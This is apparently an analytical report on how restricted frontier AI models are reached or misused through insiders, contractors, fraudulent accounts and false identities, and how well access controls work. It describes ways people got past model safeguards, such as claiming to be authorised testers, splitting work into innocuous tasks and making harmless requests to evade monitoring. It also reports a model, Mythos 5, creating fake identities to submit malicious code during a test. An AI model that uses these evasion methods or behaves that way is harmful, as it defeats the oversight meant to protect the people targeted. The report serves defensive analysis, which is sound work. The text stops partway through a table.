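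He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI has confirmed that it found a recorder and says it identified the employee responsible, but no court has decided whether he planted it.

OpenAI also said in October, while the FBI was still investigating, that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because a recorder in a meeting room captures conversations, not files such as model weights. Recordings of executives could still reveal a great deal about how OpenAI designs its models and what it planned to release.

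If the allegations are true, the controls that failed at Google would have helped little here, because a recorder doesn't have to send anything through the company's network. A standard background check probably wouldn't have raised concerns about Alfozan's work history either. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no security camera when somebody installed the device, although cameras elsewhere recorded him near it nearly a dozen times in September. The physical search worked well, finding the recorder within about two days.

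The company's response afterwards is harder to judge. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan returned to the room on 5 October and looked behind the television, and that around the same day he left a bag containing a second recorder elsewhere in the office. OpenAI told Forlini that between the discovery and the arrest it restricted Alfozan's access, suspended his network account, put him on leave and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI. If the restrictions on his movements were already in place on 5 October, they failed. But investigators may have deliberately left him some access, in which case the visit gave them footage of him checking for the device.

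Officials presented the case as a national security matter from the start. Attorney General Todd Blanche called it an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal sensitive communications. The next day, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that nobody had alleged that a foreign government directed the engineer.

At a bail hearing on 19 October, prosecutors argued that Alfozan might flee. They said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI project, and that he had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. In *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, Metz and Mekelburg also report that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his entire bond. His lawyers replied that immigration rules required his wife to leave the country by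 12 October and that he was about to start parental leave. Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody.

The government's position had weakened by late November. Prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. On 24 November Tse said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew.

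But at the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens that allegedly captured meetings at OpenAI. He also said they had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier statement, because an engineer may have confidential material for his work without having stolen it. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that prosecutors have also objected that the defence's request for release wrongly assumed "that the government's investigation is complete".

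His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, although his lawyers plan to seek a delay. Until it is tried, the case is some evidence that a physical search can find a recorder, but weaker evidence that a foreign state has placed or recruited someone inside OpenAI. His contacts in Saudi Arabia may have been about a job rather than secrets.

### Remote workers under stolen names

An attacker who can't recruit an employee may try to get hired instead. North Korea has done this on a large scale, mainly to earn money. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs using the identities of real Americans. The employer sends a laptop to a paid helper in the United States, who keeps it at home and connects it to the internet so that the worker can operate it from abroad. The worker then appears to be working from an American address.

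In July 2025 a US court sentenced one of these helpers, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to 102 months in prison. The Justice Department said her scheme had used 68 stolen identities to get workers into 309 American businesses and had brought in more than $17 million. A month earlier, the department had announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. It also charged members of another group that had allegedly used more than 80 people's identities to get jobs at over 100 companies.

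One of those companies was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Prosecutors alleged that someone overseas used a company laptop to access technical data covered by US export controls. Schemes to earn salaries can therefore also lead to theft. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some North Korean workers had copied their employers' code and threatened to publish it unless they were paid a ransom.

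A defence contractor that uses AI is a different target from a company that trains the most capable models, and none of the leading AI developers appears to have publicly confirmed hiring a North Korean worker. A case disclosed in July 2024 by KnowBe4, which sells security training, suggests what such a hire might look like. The company had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team who turned out to be North Korean. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, which found nothing wrong because the identity he used belonged to a real person. KnowBe4's security staff noticed when his new laptop began loading malicious software, and they isolated it the same evening. The company said he had not obtained any of its data.

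An employer can prevent much of this by meeting new staff in person to check their documents and hand over their laptops. Video interviews are weaker protection than they used to be. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its model Claude to prepare for interviews and then to do the job, and that some apparently couldn't have done it without Claude.

These checks do little against a more patient state, which could send the kind of trained candidate RAND describes instead of an impostor on a video call. That candidate is a real graduate who applies in his own name and comes to the office every day.

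### What the absence of known weight thefts means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true a year later. Ding took infrastructure designs, and OpenAI says it has seen no sign that Alfozan took weights. In a civil trade-secrets case from August 2025, xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, accused a former engineer of copying confidential material before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

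Model weights have also leaked without a secret operation by an attacker. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer was responsible. That person had legitimate access to the file and apparently gave it away without being bribed or threatened. The leak became known because the copy was posted publicly, whereas a spy would have kept it secret.

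The number of publicly known cases depends on how many attempts occur, what share of them companies detect, and what share of the detected attempts become public. Suppose, for illustration, that companies detect one attempt in five and that one detected attempt in four becomes public. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of becoming publicly known. If there had been 20 independent attempts, the chance that none would be known is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If there had been no attempts, it would be 100%. Having no known cases would therefore be less than three times as likely with no attempts as with 20, so it is only weak evidence that there were no attempts.

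The real rates are unknown, but both are probably low. A developer can easily miss an employee copying a file. If it does discover the theft, it may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly to avoid worrying customers and investors. Prosecutors can keep a case sealed, as they sought to do before Alfozan's arrest. Even a successful investigation takes time. Ding was first indicted more than 21 months after his first upload, so a theft that started in 2026 might not become public until 2028.

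Insiders who get caught are also unlikely to be typical. Ding presented his company at an investor conference while still working at Google. A professional would avoid that kind of mistake, so a list of known insiders will contain too many amateurs and too few people working for states.

The absence of known cases is stronger evidence against some kinds of theft than others. A criminal who stole a leading model and sold access to it would need customers, and somebody would probably talk eventually. A state could run the model on its own computers for a small number of operators, and the developer might never find out. The public record is consistent with Commey's invented example, in which theft accounts for nearly a third of the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, but it is also consistent with a much lower figure.

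## Contractors, customers and false identities as a route in

A developer decides how carefully to check the people it hires, but once it gives a partner access to a restricted model, the partner decides who uses it. The partner may also have contractors, a help desk that resets passwords, and suppliers whose software runs on its network. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people probably had access to Claude Mythos Preview at the 40 or so companies that received it first, which made a leak nearly inevitable. By then, outsiders had reportedly been using the model for two weeks.

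### The vendor environment that led to Mythos Preview

Most of the public detail about this case comes from one unnamed person. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg had seen documents, and The Next Web adds that the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

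The forum was a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes at length from Bloomberg's report on how they got in. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, and so had permission to use some of the company's models and testing software. To find Mythos, the group guessed its online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. They knew that format from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that does AI training work for several leading developers. The source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

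If this account is right, a contractor's worker used a valid login for something the job didn't cover, and nobody had to break into Anthropic. That would make the worker an insider, even though there is no sign of a foreign sponsor. Anthropic also seems to have relied partly on outsiders not knowing where the model was. Checking every request against a list of people approved to use Mythos would probably have kept the group out.

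The group avoided requests about cybersecurity and asked Mythos to build simple websites, so that Anthropic would be less likely to notice them. Filters for dangerous requests can't detect intruders who make only harmless ones. Anthropic might have done better by comparing the accounts using Mythos with the accounts authorized to use it.

Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Anthropic did not confirm when the access began, how many people had it, how they found the model or whether they reached other models. Its wording suggests it learned of the problem from Bloomberg, though it hasn't said so.

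Anthropic later revoked the hobbyists' access but does not appear to have published the results of its investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone else used the same route before the group talked to a journalist. Lindner told Fortune that if a random forum could get in, China already had, but this is a guess. A state could recruit a contractor and deduce the model's location in the same way, but the hobbyists' success is not evidence that one did.

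### How the risk grows with each organisation

The 1% yearly chance used earlier for Glasswing's partners was only an illustration. If each of *n* independent organisations has a yearly chance *p* of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Because the result depends on *p*, the table adds a lower and a higher value, which are also invented.

| Yearly chance per organisation | 12 organisations | 50 organisations | 200 organisations |
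|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 11% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 46% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

For the overall chance to stay at 10% with 200 organisations, each one's yearly chance would have to be about 1 in 1,900, which would be hard for a hospital or a water company to achieve.

One careless partner can add more risk than many careful ones. If 12 organisations each have a 1% chance of a breach, adding one with a 20% chance raises the chance of at least one breach from 11% to 29%. A developer may therefore reduce its risk more by improving or removing its weakest partner than by turning away several careful applicants.

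The formula's main weakness is that it treats organisations as independent, but they share suppliers. The breach at Mercor began with LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Hackers targeting Mercor got in through the compromised tool and allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data. Some of that data then helped a separate group find a restricted model at Anthropic, so a flaw in one tool weakened both Mercor and a company that had nothing to do with the original break-in.

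Anthropic's models reached the open internet during four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, names the partner in the first three incidents as Irregular and blames a configuration error. No attacker was involved, but one supplier's mistake recurred across several tests. Anthropic said it would check outside testing partners' systems more rigorously.

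The formula doesn't account for shared suppliers. Suppose all 200 partners depend on one supplier, and the only risk is a 1% yearly chance that somebody breaks into it and, through it, into every partner. The chance of any compromise in a year drops from 87% to 1%, but a compromise affects all 200 partners. Both cases average two compromised partners a year. Real organisations have some risks of their own and some in common, so the formula probably overstates the chance that at least one partner will be compromised, and it doesn't show how many could be compromised together.

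### Recipients who passed on the weights

The Discord group's access was at least something Anthropic could end. Developers that gave outsiders the weights themselves had no such option.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Academics and other researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta granted access case by case under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the files for download on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept circulating. Within days of the leak, a programmer published software that ran the smallest version on an ordinary laptop.

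Meta's application process resembled today's verified access in that the company had decided each recipient had a good reason to want the model. Even if Meta was right about nearly everyone, one person could still share the files. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk. In July the company released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most commercial uses, so the leak had made the earlier model widely available a few months before Meta chose that kind of release itself.

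An employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked one of the company's models in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the model was watermarked. A watermark can help a developer work out which customer's copy leaked, which may deter recipients who expect the developer to check, but it can't retrieve the file. Mensch called the model old and suggested on the download page that the person who posted it might credit Mistral.

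Neither leak seems to have caused a serious attack, but the leaked models were far less capable than Mythos. A similar leak of a model that can write working exploits would end the defenders' lead over anyone with enough hardware to run it. This is a strong reason to give partners hosted access, even if their staff are as trustworthy as the researchers Meta approved.

### Customers under false names

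An attacker can also pretend to be a customer. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's reports on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to rivals secretly distilling Claude.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories buy access from proxy services. These services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen or fake credit cards, and also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced accounts that Anthropic banned, and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

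In February 2026 Anthropic accused three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

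The reported numbers grew over the following months. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic alleged that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026). In September, Anthropic (2026) described campaigns by seven China-based laboratories and gave totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable.

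| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure published |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in a ten-day campaign |
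| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The other two show how far the resale trade has developed. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax, and Anthropic thinks the purpose was to collect the exchanges of the reseller's customers.

Users sometimes don't know which model is answering them. Anthropic says Moonshot quietly forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Anthropic judged that one of these customers, who was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person, was likely to be linked to the Chinese military. Anthropic could not have discovered that customer by checking the account holder's identity.

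#### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence. In February it relied on internet addresses, shared infrastructure and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies that had seen the same activity supported some of its findings. Just Security reports that OpenAI has made a similar complaint to Congress about DeepSeek employees.

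These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic also used the February report to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so it has a political reason to publicise the problem. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September allegations. Fortune (2026) raises the question of where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. People can reasonably disagree about whether training on a rival model's answers is acceptable, but opening accounts with stolen cards is fraud however the accounts are used.

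#### What this means for restricted models

Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. That is encouraging but not strong evidence that none occurred, because the company apparently did not notice the Discord group until a journalist called.

Zhipu's attempt to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Fable, the public model with strong safeguards, is better evidence that restrictions work. The safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu gave up. Its staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse it describes from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos-class models.

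An attacker may also gain some of a restricted model's abilities by copying a public model. Anthropic says its research found that a model trained on Claude's answers can gain dangerous abilities in cybersecurity or biology even if few of the answers concern those subjects. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. If this finding is right, a developer would also have to protect its public models, which is much harder because millions of people use them.

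Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them all at once, because banning them one at a time achieves little. It blocks requests that look like copying, and Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full reasoning. Anthropic may also require identity verification for accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. These measures have not stopped the trade: after Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

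Detection depends heavily on volume. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic could see the pattern only when it compared thousands of them. An attacker who wants an exploit for one target may need only a few hundred answers rather than millions, and could get them from a single account, leaving no pattern across accounts to find.

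The February report also lists security research programmes, educational accounts and programmes for start-ups among the routes that fraudsters exploited most often to set up accounts. People were therefore already posing as security researchers to get access to ordinary models. Impostors stand to gain considerably more from a programme that gives security researchers extra abilities.

### Callers who claim to be locked out

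Taking over a real customer's account can be easier than inventing a customer. An attacker can phone the customer organisation's help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a password or phone, and ask for a reset. Help desks exist to get people working again quickly, and many companies hire a contractor to run theirs, so the person who answers may never have met the employee being impersonated.

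In a July 2025 lawsuit, Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, alleged that in August 2023 a caller got its outsourced help desk to reset an employee's login without proving who he was. Clorox put the damage at about $380 million. Cognizant, the contractor, replied that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow help-desk service and was responsible for its own cybersecurity. Marks & Spencer, the British retailer, has also said that the attackers who disrupted its business in 2025 got in through impersonation involving a third party. It expected the attack to cost about £300 million.

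Impersonating an account holder would work against a partner's account as well as any other, though no public case appears to involve a restricted AI model. Hardware keys don't rule it out, because people lose them and somebody must have the authority to replace them. The account's security then depends on whether a caller can persuade that person to register a new key.

Information about staff makes an impersonation more convincing. *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, reports that in October 2026 an intruder got into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through another company's business software. Anthropic said it closed the access the same day and the intruder had not reached users' messages, source code or model weights. But depending on what the intruder saw, a personnel record could help a caller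 answer a help desk's questions.

An organisation can reduce this risk by calling the employee back on a number it already has, or by asking a manager who knows the person to confirm the request. A developer could also suspend a user's access to a restricted model whenever their login is reset, and restore it only after confirming who they are. Each organisation would have at most 25 or 75 such users, so the delay would cause little disruption.

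### The false maintainer of xz Utils

The person or group behind the name "Jia Tan" kept up the pretence for more than two years, while a caller has to do so for only a few minutes.

XZ Utils is a free set of file compression tools included in many Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it alone and unpaid. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* traces the deception to late October 2021, when Jia Tan appeared on the project's mailing list. According to Dark Reading's *Attacker Social-Engineered Backdoor Code Into XZ Utils*, Jia Tan submitted small, harmless improvements over the following months, and Collin eventually began to accept them.

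From April 2022, accounts under the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over some of the work. He replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that health problems had limited what he could do. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, treats all three identities as part of one effort to take over the project. To Collin, they would have looked like two impatient users and a helpful volunteer.

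By the end of November, bug reports were going to Jia Tan as well as Collin. Jia Tan published a new version of the software in March 2023. As co-maintainer, he could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In February 2024 he hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. The code would have let whoever held a secret key into affected machines through SSH, which administrators use to log in remotely.

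Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He investigated and found the XZ Utils backdoor, which no routine check had caught. He disclosed it on 29 March 2024, before it had reached most widely used versions of Linux. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) points out that in 2021 the account behind the backdoor had replaced a piece of code in a different project with a less secure one, and nobody had noticed at the time.

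Nobody appears to have publicly established who Jia Tan was. The patience involved suggests that a state was responsible, and many observers have assumed so, but the evidence is circumstantial.

### What xz Utils implies for open-source maintainers

No known case involves a false maintainer applying for access to a restricted model, so what follows is inference from xz Utils.

A programme that judges maintainers by their work would probably have accepted Jia Tan in 2023. He had contributed for well over a year, released an official version and won the trust of the project's founder. A passport check would have been a bigger obstacle, because the name may not have belonged to anyone. But an attacker with two years to prepare can obtain someone else's documents or find a real person to act as the maintainer.

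A false maintainer may gain more from reports of flaws in his project than from access to the model. Developers that find flaws in open-source software report them privately to its maintainers. According to figures Krikorian cites, about 1,500 of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed to open-source projects were still unpatched in late May. Even without an account on the model, a false maintainer would receive details of flaws reported to his own project and could delay fixing them while he or his employer exploited them.

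Projects with one overworked maintainer are probably the ones that most need help from an AI model. They are also the easiest to take over, since a tired volunteer has good reason to welcome anyone who offers to help. xz Utils may not be unusual, since Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* mentions a warning from two open-source foundations that similar takeover attempts had already targeted JavaScript projects.

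AI could also reduce the work needed to run false personas. Somebody had to write Jia Tan's patches and the complaints from his supposed users over many months. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that in a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share and develop software. Earning a maintainer's trust is much harder than submitting code, but a model that can do the routine work would let an attacker try many projects at once.

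Excluding volunteer maintainers would be a poor response, because they are often the only people who can repair the software. The defensive level open to them also keeps most of the safeguards, so a false maintainer would gain less from an account than a false member of a red team. A developer could instead delay access after a project changes hands and look more closely at a maintainer whom nobody in the community has met. It could also send flaw reports to two people where a project has them. Collin's project had two maintainers by 2023, but one was Jia Tan, so the second recipient would sometimes have to come from outside the project, such as a Linux distributor that ships the software.

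## Whether controlled access reduces misuse

An attacker can get to a restricted model through a contractor, a stolen login or a false identity, but a restriction that fails against some attackers may still stop many others. It is hard to tell how many, because most of the evidence comes from developers, who can count only the misuse they notice.

### Who each measure stops

Limiting a model to fewer people keeps out attackers who can neither qualify for an account nor take over someone else's. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attackers wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen routes to it, all of which failed. Limiting access does less to stop someone who already has a way in, like the contractor's worker in the Discord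 group that gained access to Mythos Preview.

Refusals stop people who ask openly for something harmful, but an attacker who disguises a request may get an answer. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the cell got others through by hiding what the software was for and spreading the work over many sessions. The cell test-fired one rocket, apparently without success.

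Monitoring, as the campaigns to copy Claude showed, catches heavy use more easily than a few well-chosen requests.

Fear of being identified deters many ordinary criminals, but it has little effect on somebody using another person's account. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties and media organisations for a month with stolen API keys. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners, so any suspicion would have fallen on the owners first.

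Closing an account stops a casual user who has only one, but it merely interrupts an attacker with a supply of accounts, such as the Alibaba operators who moved to a second pool.

These measures tend to fail against the same attackers. A state that can supply a convincing false identity has little to fear from being identified, and it can also replace a closed account and pay experts to disguise its requests. A developer that uses all five measures therefore gains less protection against a state than it would if the measures failed independently of one another.

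### GTG-1002 and the claim to be testing security

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved each major step. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

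Anthropic trains Claude not to help with attacks like this. The operators got around that training partly by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also divided the campaign into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic eventually detected them through their sustained activity and spent ten days finding and banning their accounts.

A claimed purpose is weak evidence because anyone can make one up. Suppose one in 100 people who ask for help with a break-in is an attacker. If all 100 say they are authorised testers, the chance that a given one of them is an attacker is still 1%. A developer learns more from evidence that an attacker would struggle to produce, such as confirmation from the client who ordered the test.

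Some attackers may also have the kind of record that a verification programme looks for. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands ransoms, claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies. According to Anthropic, the same person had broken into both companies and extorted them.

The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is abusive, even outside security work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone, where the same request to translate a text or change some code could be innocent or abusive.

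### What 832 banned accounts show

The largest published set of cases comes from Anthropic's own staff. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It excludes banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, producing 13,873 observations.

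They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Traditional risk formulas multiply these factors, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. With addition, somebody who built working malicious software still gets a high score even if Anthropic knows of no victim. The score therefore measures how much a case should worry defenders, and a rise in scores does not show that attackers did more damage.

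Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, but those accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Better detection may explain part of this rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, and in principle could explain all of it. Suppose that 500 serious and 500 minor offenders used Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 10% of the serious offenders and 20% of the minor ones in the first half, it would have banned 50 and 100 accounts, and serious offenders would make up 33% of the bans. If it then caught 25% of the serious offenders and still 20% of the minor ones in the second half, it would have banned 125 and 100, and the serious share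 would be 56%. The published figures would look the same, even though the offenders had not changed. Guru and colleagues do have a separate reason to think behaviour changed, because more users were asking for the kind of help that implies they were already inside a network.

The finding about skill matters more for access policy. A user's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28), and unskilled people were getting help with serious attacks. In October 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) reported that attackers using OpenAI's models were mostly doing familiar things faster, without gaining new offensive abilities. If models now give beginners such abilities, deterring beginners prevents more harm than it used to.

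The study can't show whether restricting access reduces misuse. It covers models that were available to the general public, ends the month before Project Glasswing began, and doesn't compare verified users with unverified ones.

### State-linked attackers on ordinary models

In some of the most serious cases in the September 2026 report, states or people who appeared to be acting in a state's interest used commercially available Claude models.

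One group, whose activity matched public reporting on the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer detected it. Defenders have long relied on detection to force attackers into slow and costly repairs, and automating those repairs saves attackers much of the time and money.

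Another group, made up of Chinese-speaking operators including two undergraduates, had Claude search around the clock for flaws in security products and network equipment. According to Anthropic, the group found several previously unknown flaws in one major security product and confirmed them in its laboratory. A separate search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

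These cases limit what anyone can expect from restricting the strongest model. A determined group can already use commercially available models to search for new flaws. Restriction might still deny it a faster or more reliable tool, but the group still wouldn't have to work by hand.

### Why so few cases on restricted models is weak evidence

Almost none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is consistent with restricted access reducing misuse, but there are other explanations.

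Fable was on general sale for only about two of the nine months the report covers. When attackers did try Fable, its filters may have diverted them to Opus. Anthropic also chose its cases as notable examples, so they are not a complete count.

Mythos had few users. Suppose that 5,000 people had access and that one user in 10,000 misuses any given model seriously enough to appear in such a report. The expected number of Mythos cases would be 0.5, and the chance of seeing none would be about 61%. Restriction would have reduced misuse by limiting the number of users, even if the approved users were no more honest than anyone else. That reduction would shrink as the developer admitted more people.

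Banned accounts are also a poor guide to the accounts that Anthropic didn't catch. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. The attackers who keep using Anthropic's models are probably less careful than average, like the insiders who get caught.

Prevented attacks are even harder to count. People leave no record if they give up after reading that a programme requires a passport, or if they give up on Claude and succeed with another model. A developer could learn something by tightening its rules for a randomly chosen group of accounts first and comparing the misuse it finds in that group with the misuse it finds among the other accounts, but it would still see only what happened on its own systems.

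Cases where an attacker changed its approach are more informative. For example, Zhipu switched from Fable to models that it thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic describes something similar in biology.

### Biology

When applicants want a model for software security work, a developer can ask whether the owner of a system agreed to a test. The developer can't do this for research on a virus, which has no owner. The same experiment can help one laboratory design a vaccine and another make a pathogen more dangerous, and the difference may depend on what somebody does with the results years later.

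#### Filters and vetted access

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested the model could give malicious users abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. The block also stopped people from asking about their own lab results. Anthropic retrained the filter in August, and in its tests the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker model, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

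Anthropic and OpenAI both give vetted biologists more access to their models. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions on biology. In the newer version 5.1, Fable is still public and Mythos is still restricted, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

Vetted organisations can use OpenAI's main models for biology, and can apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that people who build defences against biological threats should have an advantage over those who create them. Selected institutions that already have contracts with OpenAI can also seek a less restricted service. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists an institution's biosafety and security controls among the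 factors OpenAI considers.

#### Why credentials are not enough

A biologist's credentials are no better evidence of intent than a security tester's. A weapons programme needs qualified biologists, and a state running one can also give them real jobs at legitimate laboratories.

An applicant may even sincerely believe that their work is peaceful. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them its real purpose. A researcher in that position could describe the work to an AI company as peaceful and pass any test of honesty.

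Besides relying on credentials, OpenAI uses the terms in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to ask customers for channels for reporting misconduct, regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. These are sensible precautions against a dishonest scientist at an honest institution, since colleagues are better placed than OpenAI to notice suspicious behaviour. They offer little protection if the institution is part of a weapons programme, because the person responsible for reporting misuse would also be working for the programme.

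#### Anthropic's five cases

The September report includes five cases of research that could have aided biological weapons. In each case, the users had evaded Anthropic's ban on their region. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

| Research | What happened on Claude |
|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus that could make it spread or evade immunity better | The filter blocked the original requests, but Claude later helped edit the research |
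| How bird flu adapts to mammals | The researcher worked only with two weak models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
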